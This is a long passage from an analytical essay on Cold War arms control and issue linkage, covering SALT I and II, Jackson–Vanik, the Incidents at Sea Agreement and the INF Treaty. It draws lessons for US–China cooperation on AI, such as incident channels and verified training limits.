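Both governments had an obvious occasion to use linkage in May 1972, but neither did. If Nixon had carried out his 30 April threat to cancel the summit, or if Brezhnev had refused to receive him while the United States was bombing North Vietnam, they would have signed nothing that month. They were able to sign SALT I because both sides compartmentalized, keeping arms control separate from the war. In *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary, 1972*, Chernyaev (2012), a Soviet official, wrote that the transcripts of the talks struck him by how little ideology they contained, and that he thought the two countries had "crossed the Rubicon".

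Defenders of linkage can reply that Brezhnev kept Vietnam separate because he stood to lose the arms agreements, the prospect of trade, and a statement of principles that Soviet leaders valued as recognition of their equality. A canceled summit could also have pushed Washington closer to Beijing. On this view, Nixon and Kissinger had made the relationship valuable enough to survive an attack on a Soviet ally. That is plausible, and it would support the case for broad détente. But Brezhnev's wish for an arms agreement predated their policy. Moscow had been prepared to start talks in September 1968, before Nixon was elected, and it had its own worries about China and military spending.

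The evidence for linkage is strongest within arms control and weakest for Vietnam. In arms control, Moscow wanted limits on defenses and Washington wanted limits on offensive missiles, and the announcement of May 1971 joined the two goals. On Vietnam, even in early June 1972, Dobrynin could report only that Moscow had sent Hanoi a summary of the summit talks and still planned to send the Soviet president, Nikolai Podgorny, there, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

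The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972, during the Vietnam War but at the height of détente. The case shows that a thaw can survive a severe conflict over a third country, but it is less useful than it looks for judging whether cooperation needs a thaw, because it doesn't show whether the agreements would have been possible without one.

### Jackson–Vanik

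Kissinger had left trade until last because he regarded most economic dealings with Moscow as favors to be granted after Soviet concessions. Dobrynin raised trade again soon after the summit. In October 1972 the two governments signed a trade agreement under which Moscow would pay $722 million to settle its Lend-Lease debts from the Second World War, and the United States would grant most-favored-nation status, meaning the lower tariffs it charged most countries. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* lists both subjects, along with export credits, in Nixon's meeting with Soviet officials on 18 October. But only Congress could approve the lower tariffs.

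That August the Soviet government had imposed a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson, who had also attacked SALT I for allowing the Soviets more missiles, wanted to use the trade agreement against the tax. He and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal tariffs and government credits to any communist country that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal fee to leave. The president could waive the rule if he had assurances that the country was moving toward free emigration, but Congress would review the waiver each year.

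Kissinger objected that his own linkage concerned Soviet conduct abroad, whereas Jackson was publicly demanding that a superpower change its domestic policy. He believed that quiet diplomacy had already raised emigration. Jackson could answer that he was only applying to emigration the principle in Nixon's 1969 letter, which had rejected the idea that Moscow could enjoy cooperation in one area while it behaved badly in another.

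For a while the pressure seemed to work. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, before either house had voted on the amendment. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters about the Soviet emigration policy they expected, and Jackson told reporters he would treat 60,000 visas a year as a benchmark. A week later Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to Kissinger to deny that his government had given any such assurance, and Moscow published the letter in December. Congress passed the trade law anyway. A separate law limited new credits from the Export-Import Bank, the U.S. government's trade lender, to $300 million over four years, far less than Moscow had hoped for.

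President Gerald Ford signed the trade law on 3 January 1975. On 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force on these terms.

| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 13,000 |
| 1972 | 32,000 |
| 1973 | 35,000 |
| 1974 | 21,000 |
| 1975 | 13,000 |
| 1976 | 14,000 |
| 1977 | 17,000 |
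| 1978 | 29,000 |
| 1979 | 51,000 |

Most of the increase in Soviet Jewish emigration came before Jackson proposed his amendment, which supports Kissinger. The fall began in 1974, before the amendment became law, so the law cannot explain all of it. The Middle East war of October 1973 had probably also made Israel less attractive to emigrants. Jackson's supporters can cite 1979, when emigration reached its highest level of the decade with the amendment in force. But Moscow was then also hoping for American approval of a second arms treaty, SALT II, so better trade terms were not its only reason to let people go. The figures are better evidence that a thaw helps than they are for any claim about the amendment itself.

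Moscow did not retaliate by ending the arms talks. Ford and Brezhnev met in Helsinki that July and discussed SALT II but made no real progress. Once again the Soviets had kept arms control separate from a dispute that mattered a great deal to them.

### Trading concessions and making threats

When linkage is a trade, each government gives way on the issue it cares about less and gains on the one it cares about more, and if either refuses, nothing changes. When it is a threat, a government that refuses ends up worse off than before. The same proposal may look like either, depending on what each side takes as the starting point. Senators believed they were withholding a favor until Moscow earned it, while Soviet leaders believed that Washington had already promised the lower tariffs in 1972 and was now demanding more in return.

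The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett analyzed trades across issues in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979). Suppose that one agreement would bring the United States a gain of 3 and the Soviet Union a loss of 1, while another would do the reverse. Each would fail on its own because the losing government would reject it, and governments seldom compensate each other in cash. Together, the two agreements give each side a net gain of 2. The May 1971 arrangement on missiles and missile defenses had roughly this form.

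The political scientist Ernst Haas was interested in which packages of linked issues last. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980) he contrasted tactical linkage, where a negotiator joins unrelated issues for leverage, with substantive linkage, where the parties come to believe that the issues affect each other. Missiles and missile defenses are linked substantively, since a country that fears its missiles will not get through has reason to build more. The Vietnam War had no such connection to the number of missile silos. By Haas's standard, a "chips for safety" deal would be partly substantive, because advanced chips help determine how powerful a model a country can train. Tying chips to an incident channel would be almost purely tactical.

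Arthur Stein, another political scientist, used simple two-player games in *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) to separate linkage that both sides want from linkage that one side imposes through coercion or threats. Carrying out a threat often hurts the side that made it. Nixon would have lost his arms agreements in an election year if he had canceled the Moscow summit, so Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that he would do it.

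In a fourth work, *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston asked whether companies that compete in several markets find it easier to keep prices high, since each can answer a price cut in one market with a price war in all of them. They found that the extra contact makes no difference if the firms and markets are all alike, because a firm that decides to cheat will do so everywhere at once. When the markets differ, strong reasons to cooperate in one can make up for reasons that are too weak in another. The same logic applies to governments with several agreements.

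### A worked example

Suppose two governments deal with each other repeatedly. In each round, keeping an agreement is worth *c* more to a government than having none. Cheating brings it an extra gain of *g* once, after which the other side ends the agreement for good. The government values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, since leaders care less about distant benefits or may not be in office to enjoy them.

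A cheater gives up *c* in every later round. Those losses are worth *c* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …), which equals *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*). The agreement therefore holds if *g* is no greater than this total. With *d* at 0.6, *d*/(1 − *d*) is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Agreement | *g* | *c* | 1.5 × *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deal alone | 2 | 2 | 3 | Holds |
| Trade deal alone | 4 | 3 | 4.5 | Holds |
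| Trade deal alone, after its value falls | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | Fails |
| AI deal tied to the weakened trade deal | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | Both fail |
| Harder AI deal alone | 4 | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| Sturdier trade deal alone | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | Holds |
| Harder AI deal tied to the sturdier trade deal | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | Both hold |

In the first four rows, the AI deal and the trade deal both hold until trade becomes less valuable, perhaps because one country finds other suppliers. If the governments have kept the deals separate, they lose the trade deal and keep the AI deal. If they have agreed that a breach of one ends both, a government that plans to cheat on trade may as well cheat on AI too. It gains 6 and gives up only 4.5, so linking the deals ends an AI deal that would have survived alone.

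The last three rows show the opposite. The temptation to cheat on AI is greater, as it might be for limits on training powerful models, and the AI deal fails on its own. The trade deal holds with 2.5 to spare, which more than covers the AI deal's shortfall of 1, so linking the two lets both survive. Linking also reduces the patience required. This harder AI deal would hold by itself only if *d* were at least two-thirds, but as part of the package it needs a *d* of only about 0.55.

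Tying a channel for AI incidents to trade or Taiwan would mostly add ways for it to fail. Verified limits on AI development are more tempting to break than an incident channel, so they may need support from other agreements. Two hostile governments have few valuable agreements that could provide that support. The argument that détente must come first is therefore strongest for verified limits, the most demanding kind of AI cooperation.

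### What the model leaves out

In the model, each government knows whether the other cheated. In practice, a government might blame its rival for a cyberattack that criminals carried out, or mistake a permitted training run for a forbidden one. Suppose that each of two agreements has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any round, and that the alarms are independent. If an apparent breach of one agreement ends both, each agreement's risk of ending by mistake in that round rises from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. Milder punishment would reduce the damage from false alarms but make real cheating more attractive.

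It also treats the gain from cheating as temporary. If a secret breakthrough in AI gave one country a lasting military lead, the other might have no effective way to punish the cheating later, and no amount of trade would make up for that. In addition, *c* does not measure relative gains, although a government may reject an agreement that benefits it if its rival benefits more.

Finally, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker. Brezhnev needed the Central Committee's support in May 1972, and Nixon needed votes in Congress for his trade agreement. Jackson had his own aims and had less to lose than Kissinger from a breakdown with Moscow. When a president offers trade concessions in exchange for cooperation on another subject, legislators can withhold those concessions or demand more in return for them.

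## The shelving of SALT II and the return of arms control, 1975 to 1989

In November 1974, two months before Moscow turned down the American trade terms, Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok on the outline of a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II. The two governments took more than four years to finish it, and the Senate never voted on it.

### Angola and the Horn of Africa

The Vladivostok outline allowed each country 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Negotiations then stalled because Washington wanted limits on the Backfire, a Soviet bomber meant mainly for use against Europe and ships, and Moscow wanted limits on American cruise missiles. According to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996), Kissinger later admitted that disagreements inside the Ford administration were partly to blame for the delay.

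Meanwhile the superpowers took opposite sides in a civil war in Angola, which became independent of Portugal in November 1975. The CIA secretly armed two of the three rival movements. The Soviet Union armed the third, and Cuba sent it thousands of troops. In December the Senate voted 54 to 22 to cut off the covert American aid, and early in 1976 the Soviet-backed side gained control of most of the country. Kissinger still went to Moscow that January to negotiate on strategic arms. The war did more harm to détente's reputation in the United States than to the arms talks. In March Ford, who faced a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, said he would stop using the word "détente".

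Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and proposed much deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected in March. In July Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia where many ethnic Somalis live. Moscow had armed Somalia for years but switched sides and flew weapons to Ethiopia. Cuba sent more than 10,000 troops, and the Somali army retreated in March 1978. When the United States complained, Soviet diplomats pointed out that Somalia had seized Ethiopian territory.

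Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had contentious debates over whether to link the arms talks to Soviet conduct in Africa, according to the Office of the Historian. Brzezinski said publicly that Washington was not imposing linkage but that events might do so. In April 1978 the Federation of American Scientists replied that a threat to give up SALT had little credibility, because the United States wanted the treaty too.

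Brzezinski later said that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", a remark that Wilkins (2019), in *Buried in the Sands of the Ogaden*, traces to the Ogaden War. The historian Louise Woodroofe, in her book of the same title, asks how détente could survive Vietnam and then stumble in East Africa. Part of the answer may be that Nixon and Brezhnev both badly wanted their 1972 summit, whereas by 1978 many Americans doubted that détente had brought them much.

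Brzezinski's remark goes too far if taken literally. According to *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982), he said in January 1981 that the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if the two governments had finished it 8 to 12 months earlier. That would have been between June and October 1978, after most of the fighting in the Ogaden had ended. So by his own estimate, the war had damaged the treaty's chances but not destroyed them.

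### The treaty of June 1979

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. They might have signed it earlier if Washington had not announced in December 1978 that it would recognize the People's Republic of China. Moscow showed its displeasure by postponing the summit, which delayed the signing by three or four months, according to Oyos.

The overall limit in the table comes from the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, and the other limits come from NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*.

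| What the treaty counted | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981 |
| Launchers of missiles with several warheads, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of missiles with several warheads, without those bombers | 1,200 |
| Launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles with several warheads | 820 |

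Croker (1980) estimated in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* that the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle nearly a tenth of its strategic forces under SALT II. Croker, an American air force colonel who supported the treaty, wrote the study for a State Department seminar.

These limits did not cover the Backfire bomber. Brezhnev instead gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the bomber intercontinental range or increase its production rate. Croker considered the Backfire a marginal threat to the United States, but senators found it easier to explain to voters than the treaty's more technical provisions. Opponents could say that the treaty did not count a bomber able to reach America as a long-range bomber.

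### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

On 30 August 1979 Senator Frank Church, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba. A week later Carter (1979) said, in *Soviet Combat Troops in Cuba Remarks to Reporters*, that the brigade had 2,000 to 3,000 troops and about 40 tanks and might have been there for years. The CIA's *The Army Dissent Issue* dates the arrival of most or all of the unit to early 1976 at the latest. Soviet officials said it was a training unit and had been there since 1962.

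Church was the treaty's formal sponsor in the Senate, but he faced a hard re-election campaign in Idaho. In July he had endorsed the administration's denials of any Soviet build-up in Cuba. When reporters called him about a leaked intelligence report, he wanted to look tough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As in '79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*. He now said there was no likelihood that the Senate would approve SALT II while the brigade remained. Senator Henry Jackson, who already opposed the treaty, said much the same in Time's *The Storm over Cuba*.

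Moscow refused to withdraw the brigade, and Carter dropped the demand but kept asking for ratification. NZPA-Reuter's *Troops row still a threat to S.A.L.T* reported that in October Church proposed a milder condition, under which the treaty could not take effect until the president certified that the Soviet troops would have no combat role. The affair is an odd case of linkage, since Church's political position and American knowledge of Soviet conduct had changed that summer but the conduct itself had not.

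### Afghanistan and the missing votes

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of December 1979. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on SALT II. The White House (1980) said the invasion had made it "inappropriate at this time" to consider the treaty. But Carter may have been postponing a vote he expected to lose. Reagan, then running for president, said the crisis had given Carter a convenient way to avoid defeat (Mohr, 1980, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*).

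If all 100 senators voted, SALT II needed 67 votes for approval, so 34 senators could defeat it. The opposition had shown its strength in March 1977, when the Senate confirmed Paul Warnke as chief arms negotiator by only 58 votes to 40. Before the treaty was signed, Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* counted about 40 senators generally in favor and at least 20 firmly against.

Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, later estimated that the treaty had about 55 votes. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, he recalls it as "dead in the water" for months before the invasion. Rowny had campaigned against SALT II, so he had reason to remember it that way. But Croker, who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, also thought Carter shelved it because he lacked the votes, not because of Cuba or Afghanistan.

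In December, ten members of the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to issue a report hostile to SALT II, with none against and seven voting "present". The seven objected to issuing a report, so their votes do not show where they stood on the treaty. Nineteen senators also wrote to Carter that month with serious concerns, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface*. If none of them were among the 20 or so firm opponents *Time* had already counted, the opposition needed only about 14 of the 19 to reach the 34 votes that would block the treaty.

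Public support had also fallen before the invasion. Platt cites polls by NBC News and the Associated Press in which 72 percent favored the treaty in April 1979, 50 percent in July and 43 percent in September. Most of that drop came before Church's announcement about Cuba. Gallup found informed Americans about evenly divided in both September 1979 and March 1980, which suggests that the invasion of Afghanistan changed few minds among the public.

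Some evidence also suggests that the treaty could have passed. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November by nine votes to six, after rejecting amendments that Moscow would not have accepted. Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* in late October that the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, was inclined to vote for it and expected a vote that year. Carter had won a similar fight in 1978, when the Senate approved both Panama Canal treaties with one vote more than necessary. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, thought the White House had good reason for hope until the Cuban affair. Oyos judges that ratification was "too close to call" when the invasion ended the treaty's chances.

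The administration gave more than one explanation for the delay. In his televised speech on the crisis, *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, Carter said that he had asked for it "because of the Soviet aggression". Five months later, three members of his National Security Council staff, Molander, Thomson and Ermath (1980), wrote in *Memorandum From Roger Molander, James Thomson, and Fritz Ermath* that the administration had always attributed the delay to a lack of support at home and had never presented it as a response to Soviet behavior. They were describing a policy of compartmentalization that Carter's speech had blurred. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, noticed this at the time of the speech and said that Carter had "embraced linkage in a lavish way".

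SALT II was probably several Senate votes short in December 1979, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of winning the rest. The invasion is therefore a weaker example of a crisis destroying cooperation than it seems. Poor US-Soviet relations still contributed to the treaty's failure, because distrust of Moscow after its interventions in Angola and the Ogaden had helped create the shortage of votes.

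Some of the missing votes had little to do with Soviet conduct. Senator Sam Nunn, whom colleagues regarded as neutral on the treaty, wanted defense spending to rise by about 5 percent a year, according to Croker. Carter could have met that demand without any improvement in relations. Platt blames poor political management above all. Senator John Glenn, for example, asked in November 1977 for a simple table showing how well the United States could verify each limit. The administration did not send one until June 1978, and Glenn eventually opposed the treaty.

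### Keeping to an unratified treaty

Neither country ratified SALT II, but both broadly observed its limits. In November 1980 Carter urged President-elect Reagan to honor the terms, according to the Office of the Historian. Reagan had condemned the treaty as "fatally flawed", yet he agreed to comply as long as Moscow did. Brezhnev made a similar statement, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says this arrangement ended in 1986, a year after the treaty would have expired.

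The two governments complied more closely with the ceilings on multiple-warhead weapons than with the overall limit. The Soviet Union never made the required cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers and stayed at roughly 2,500. It also encrypted data from its missile tests and deployed a missile that the United States considered a breach of the treaty. But both sides retired older weapons to make room for new ones. In 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one could go to sea without exceeding the limit of 1,200 multiple-warhead missiles.

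In May 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations and announced that SALT II's limits would no longer bind the United States. That November the US Air Force exceeded the treaty's ceiling of 1,320 by putting another bomber with cruise missiles into service. Observance of the limits had therefore lasted through the worst years of the early 1980s, and Reagan abandoned them six months after his cordial first summit with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

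Compliance with SALT II lasted because exceeding the ceilings would have gained either side little. Both already had more than enough warheads, and satellites would soon have revealed extra silos or submarines. Each government could also stop complying at once if the other did, without asking a legislature. But the limits came from seven years of negotiation, most of it during détente, and two hostile governments would have found them harder to negotiate than to keep.

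### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, US and Soviet naval ships and aircraft often followed each other at close range to gather intelligence or to intimidate. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Officers on both sides worried that a captain might mistake a maneuver for an attack and open fire.

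The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the two governments signed during the Moscow summit of May 1972, set rules for such encounters:

- Ships must follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and stay well clear of formations, and those watching another ship must not hamper its movements.
- Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, and must not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
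- Aircraft crews must be careful near the other side's ships, and may not practice attacks on them or drop objects close by.
- Each government must warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement set no minimum distance between ships and did not cover submerged submarines. In March 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine hit the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in the Sea of Japan.

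After an incident, the navy with a complaint sent it to the other through the naval attachés at the two embassies. Delegations of officers also met once a year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the year's incidents, often with photographs or film. They could argue about a particular captain's actions without having to agree on who was to blame for the Cold War. The meetings drew little publicity, so neither side had much reason to make speeches. The agreement did not need the Senate's consent, and it renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice.

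The yearly reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington suspended many other exchanges, and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. But in March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson. The Pentagon cut the social events planned for that year's review in Washington, and the Soviets postponed their visit for several months. The rules stayed in force, and the navies resumed their meetings.

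The navies kept the agreement because neither wanted to lose ships or crews in an accident. It did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, after the two countries' leaders had signed a major arms treaty, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet territorial waters.

### The walkout of November 1983

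From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979, two weeks before the invasion of Afghanistan, NATO decided to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and offered to negotiate limits on both sides. Talks on these intermediate-range forces opened in Geneva in November 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviets objected that they would be destroying weapons already in place in return for an American promise not to deploy new ones.

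These talks came under severe strain on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Reagan called it a massacre but sent his negotiators back to Geneva within the week. The Soviets walked out on 23 November, a day after West Germany's parliament approved deploying American missiles. In December they declined to set a date for resuming the separate talks on long-range weapons.

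The negotiations continued despite the outrage over the airliner, but stopped over a decision about the missiles being negotiated. General hostility made a compromise less likely, and Soviet leaders in 1983 were unusually fearful of an American attack. Still, they gave the new missiles as their reason for leaving, and they had warned for months that they would walk out.

Even then the two governments continued some work on reducing nuclear risk. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines to the hotline between their capitals. In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to open new talks on intermediate-range, long-range and space weapons. Moscow had demanded that NATO first remove its new missiles, but it returned to negotiations while NATO was still deploying them. It did so partly to restrain the space-based missile defense program that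 Reagan had announced in 1983.

The new talks began in Geneva on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader, so his predecessors had already decided to return to negotiations.

### The treaty of 1987 and the thaw

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of a missile plant in each country around the clock. Previous Soviet leaders had treated such inspections as spying.

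About 100,000 Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Gorbachev had privately decided to withdraw them, but he did not announce a start date until February 1988, and the last troops left a year later. The war that had ended SALT II's remaining chance of ratification therefore did not prevent a treaty with more intrusive verification. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988, after the withdrawal had begun. Reagan's long record of hostility to Moscow also helped, because few senators could accuse him of being soft.

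The case that the thaw produced the treaty rests on Gorbachev's concessions. He accepted inspections and gave up more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he had insisted that any deal on these missiles depend on limits to American missile defenses. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the two sides finished the treaty within ten months. Ending the linkage made the agreement possible, although the linkage had been between two kinds of weapons. It is hard to imagine Brezhnev making all these concessions.

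The broader relationship was still poor when Gorbachev made his concessions. Within two weeks of the Reykjavik summit, Washington ordered 55 Soviet diplomats to leave, and Moscow expelled Americans and withdrew the US embassy's Soviet staff. Much of what people remember as the thaw came after the INF Treaty. In Moscow in May 1988, Reagan said he no longer regarded the Soviet Union as an evil empire, and that December Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000. The treaty gave each leader some evidence that the other would keep a bargain, though this one case does not settle whether trust generally grows through such steps.

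A common cause probably explains more than either account. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on competing with the West so that he could reform the Soviet economy, which gave him reason to cut missiles, leave Afghanistan and improve relations in general. The missile treaty came first partly because it was nearly ready. Reagan had proposed its central idea in 1981, and negotiators had worked on the details for years.

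Oyos credits the changed political climate with the "swift completion" of the next treaty, START I, which reduced long-range weapons. The talks opened in 1982 and the presidents signed the treaty in July 1991, so its completion was not very swift. But the treaty fits a pattern in which large cuts came only after relations had begun to improve.

### Formal limits and working rules

Between 1975 and 1989, poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union did the most harm to formal treaties that limited weapons. SALT II needed the votes of 67 senators, and each Soviet move in Africa, Cuba or Afghanistan gave some senators a reason to vote no. The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the informal observance of SALT II needed only the cooperation of the two executives and their armed forces, and both lasted through the worst of these years. They were also less demanding, since the naval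 rules eliminated no weapons and the informal limits never achieved the cut that SALT II would have required of Moscow.

For AI, this evidence favors starting with arrangements that officials can run without a Senate vote. An incident channel with a yearly review by technical staff would resemble the naval agreement. However, a government may never learn that a model failed in a foreign laboratory, whereas both crews can see a near miss at sea. Informal limits on training powerful models would also lack the satellite checks that helped sustain the SALT II ceilings.

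## Whether narrow cooperation leads to a wider thaw

Supporters of narrow agreements often hope that these will improve the whole relationship as well as solve the problem at hand. This might happen in time if officials who cooperate on one subject come to trust each other, or find that they cannot manage that subject without cooperating on others. The thaw would then result from cooperation, and cooperation would not have to wait for it.

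### Functionalism and spillover

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar working in Britain, argued in *A Working Peace System* (1943) that governments should build peace by setting up an international agency for each practical task, such as running railways or controlling disease. He expected that as people came to rely on these agencies, they would care less about borders and have more to lose from war. Scholars call this approach functionalism.

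Ernst Haas made the idea more precise in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had run a common market in coal and steel since the early 1950s. The market exposed differences in freight rates, taxes and wages, so companies and unions began to press for common rules on those as well. Haas called this process spillover.

Spillover of this kind needs interest groups that can push their governments and a joint institution they can work through. The Soviet Union had no independent companies or unions, and the United States and China have no joint institution with powers of its own. The six countries Haas studied were also on the same side of the Cold War. Even so, France boycotted the European Economic Community for seven months in 1965–66, and in 1975 Haas himself called theories of regional integration obsolescent. The smallpox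 program came closer to Mitrany's model because an international agency ran it, but its success in the 1970s did not visibly slow the decline in US–Soviet relations.

### Osgood's scheme

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side begin by making small concessions without negotiating first. That side would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule in a way the rival could check, and invite a response without demanding one. It would continue for a while even if the rival did not respond, but take larger steps only if the rival reciprocated. It would always keep enough force to retaliate.

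The sociologist Amitai Etzioni tested this against events in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). On 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America. At the United Nations, Moscow stopped opposing sending observers to Yemen, and Washington stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation. The two countries signed the hotline agreement ten days after the speech and the test ban in August, and the United States approved wheat sales in October.

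Etzioni thought the episode partly confirmed the theory. The exchange had slowed by late autumn, and it ended with Kennedy's assassination. Most of the steps required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests only months earlier. Both governments had also just been through the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union was quarreling openly with China. Kennedy's gestures may have determined when and how tensions eased, but the two sides had other reasons to ease them.

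### Why cheap gestures prove little

A government that plans to deceive its rival can make gestures that carry little risk as easily as an honest one can. Kydd (2000) modeled this problem in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* and found that a trustworthy state can still reassure a rival if it is willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than an untrustworthy state would.

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Beijing honestly wants to cooperate and a 60 percent chance that it wants to lull the United States and take advantage later. An honest government would gain 5 from the cooperation that follows a gesture, and a deceitful one would gain 3 from exploiting that cooperation.

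| Cost of the gesture | Would an honest government make it? | Would a deceitful one? | Washington's estimate of honesty after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 40 percent, as before |
| 4 | Yes | No | 100 percent |
| 6 | No | No | No gesture to judge |

If an honest government would gain 5 units of benefit from an agreement and a deceitful one would gain 3, a gesture that requires giving up between 3 and 5 units is evidence of honesty, because only the honest government would make it. But if the deceitful government stood to gain 8, it would make any gesture the honest one would, and no gesture would prove anything. Deceit is more likely to be this rewarding with limits on training powerful AI models than with an incident channel, where a government has less to gain from it.

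*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the model to Mikhail Gorbachev. In August 1985 he stopped Soviet nuclear tests, and the Reagan administration dismissed the move as propaganda because the Soviets had just completed a series of tests. Americans found it harder to dismiss his later cuts to Soviet missiles and troops.

Evidence beyond such cases is thin. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in laboratory experiments, noted that little empirical work existed on how states reassure each other. Domestic audiences may also complicate reassurance. *The Price of Peace* (2020), a study of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, found in two survey experiments with Americans that costly signals mostly changed the minds of people who needed the least reassurance, so opinion became more polarized. A Chinese concession on AI might therefore do little to persuade the American senators most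 suspicious of China.

### Networks of experts

In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons, and they kept meeting throughout the conflict. In a 1992 article on the origins of arms control, Emanuel Adler traced how a small group of American specialists worked out the case for limiting weapons by agreement, took it into the Kennedy administration and passed it on to Soviet colleagues through such meetings.

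Missile defense is the best example. At the Glassboro summit of June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that defenses would provoke a larger build-up of offensive missiles. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), credits the change to Soviet scientists who had discussed the argument with Americans. But the Soviets also had a poor defense system and feared that the Americans would build a better one, so the scientists' argument had become convenient for their leaders.

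Evangelista also explained why such influence was uneven. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach policymakers, but if they persuaded the top leader, policy could change quickly. American scientists could approach Congress, the press or several agencies, but so could people who opposed them. China's system is closer to the Soviet one in this respect. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution stressed the need for a "green light from the top" in Beijing on AI.

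### Apollo–Soyuz, seismometers and the science agreement

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and the crews spent two days visiting each other. The flight was a product of détente, agreed by Nixon and Kosygin at the Moscow summit of 1972. Engineers from the two countries had designed the docking mechanism together and visited each other's space centers. The project was a very favorable test of whether close technical work could spread goodwill. Yet within months the superpowers were arming opposite sides in Angola, and in 1982 Reagan let the space agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland. Engineers did reuse the docking design, adapting it for the American shuttle's visits to the Russian station Mir in the 1990s, after relations had recovered.

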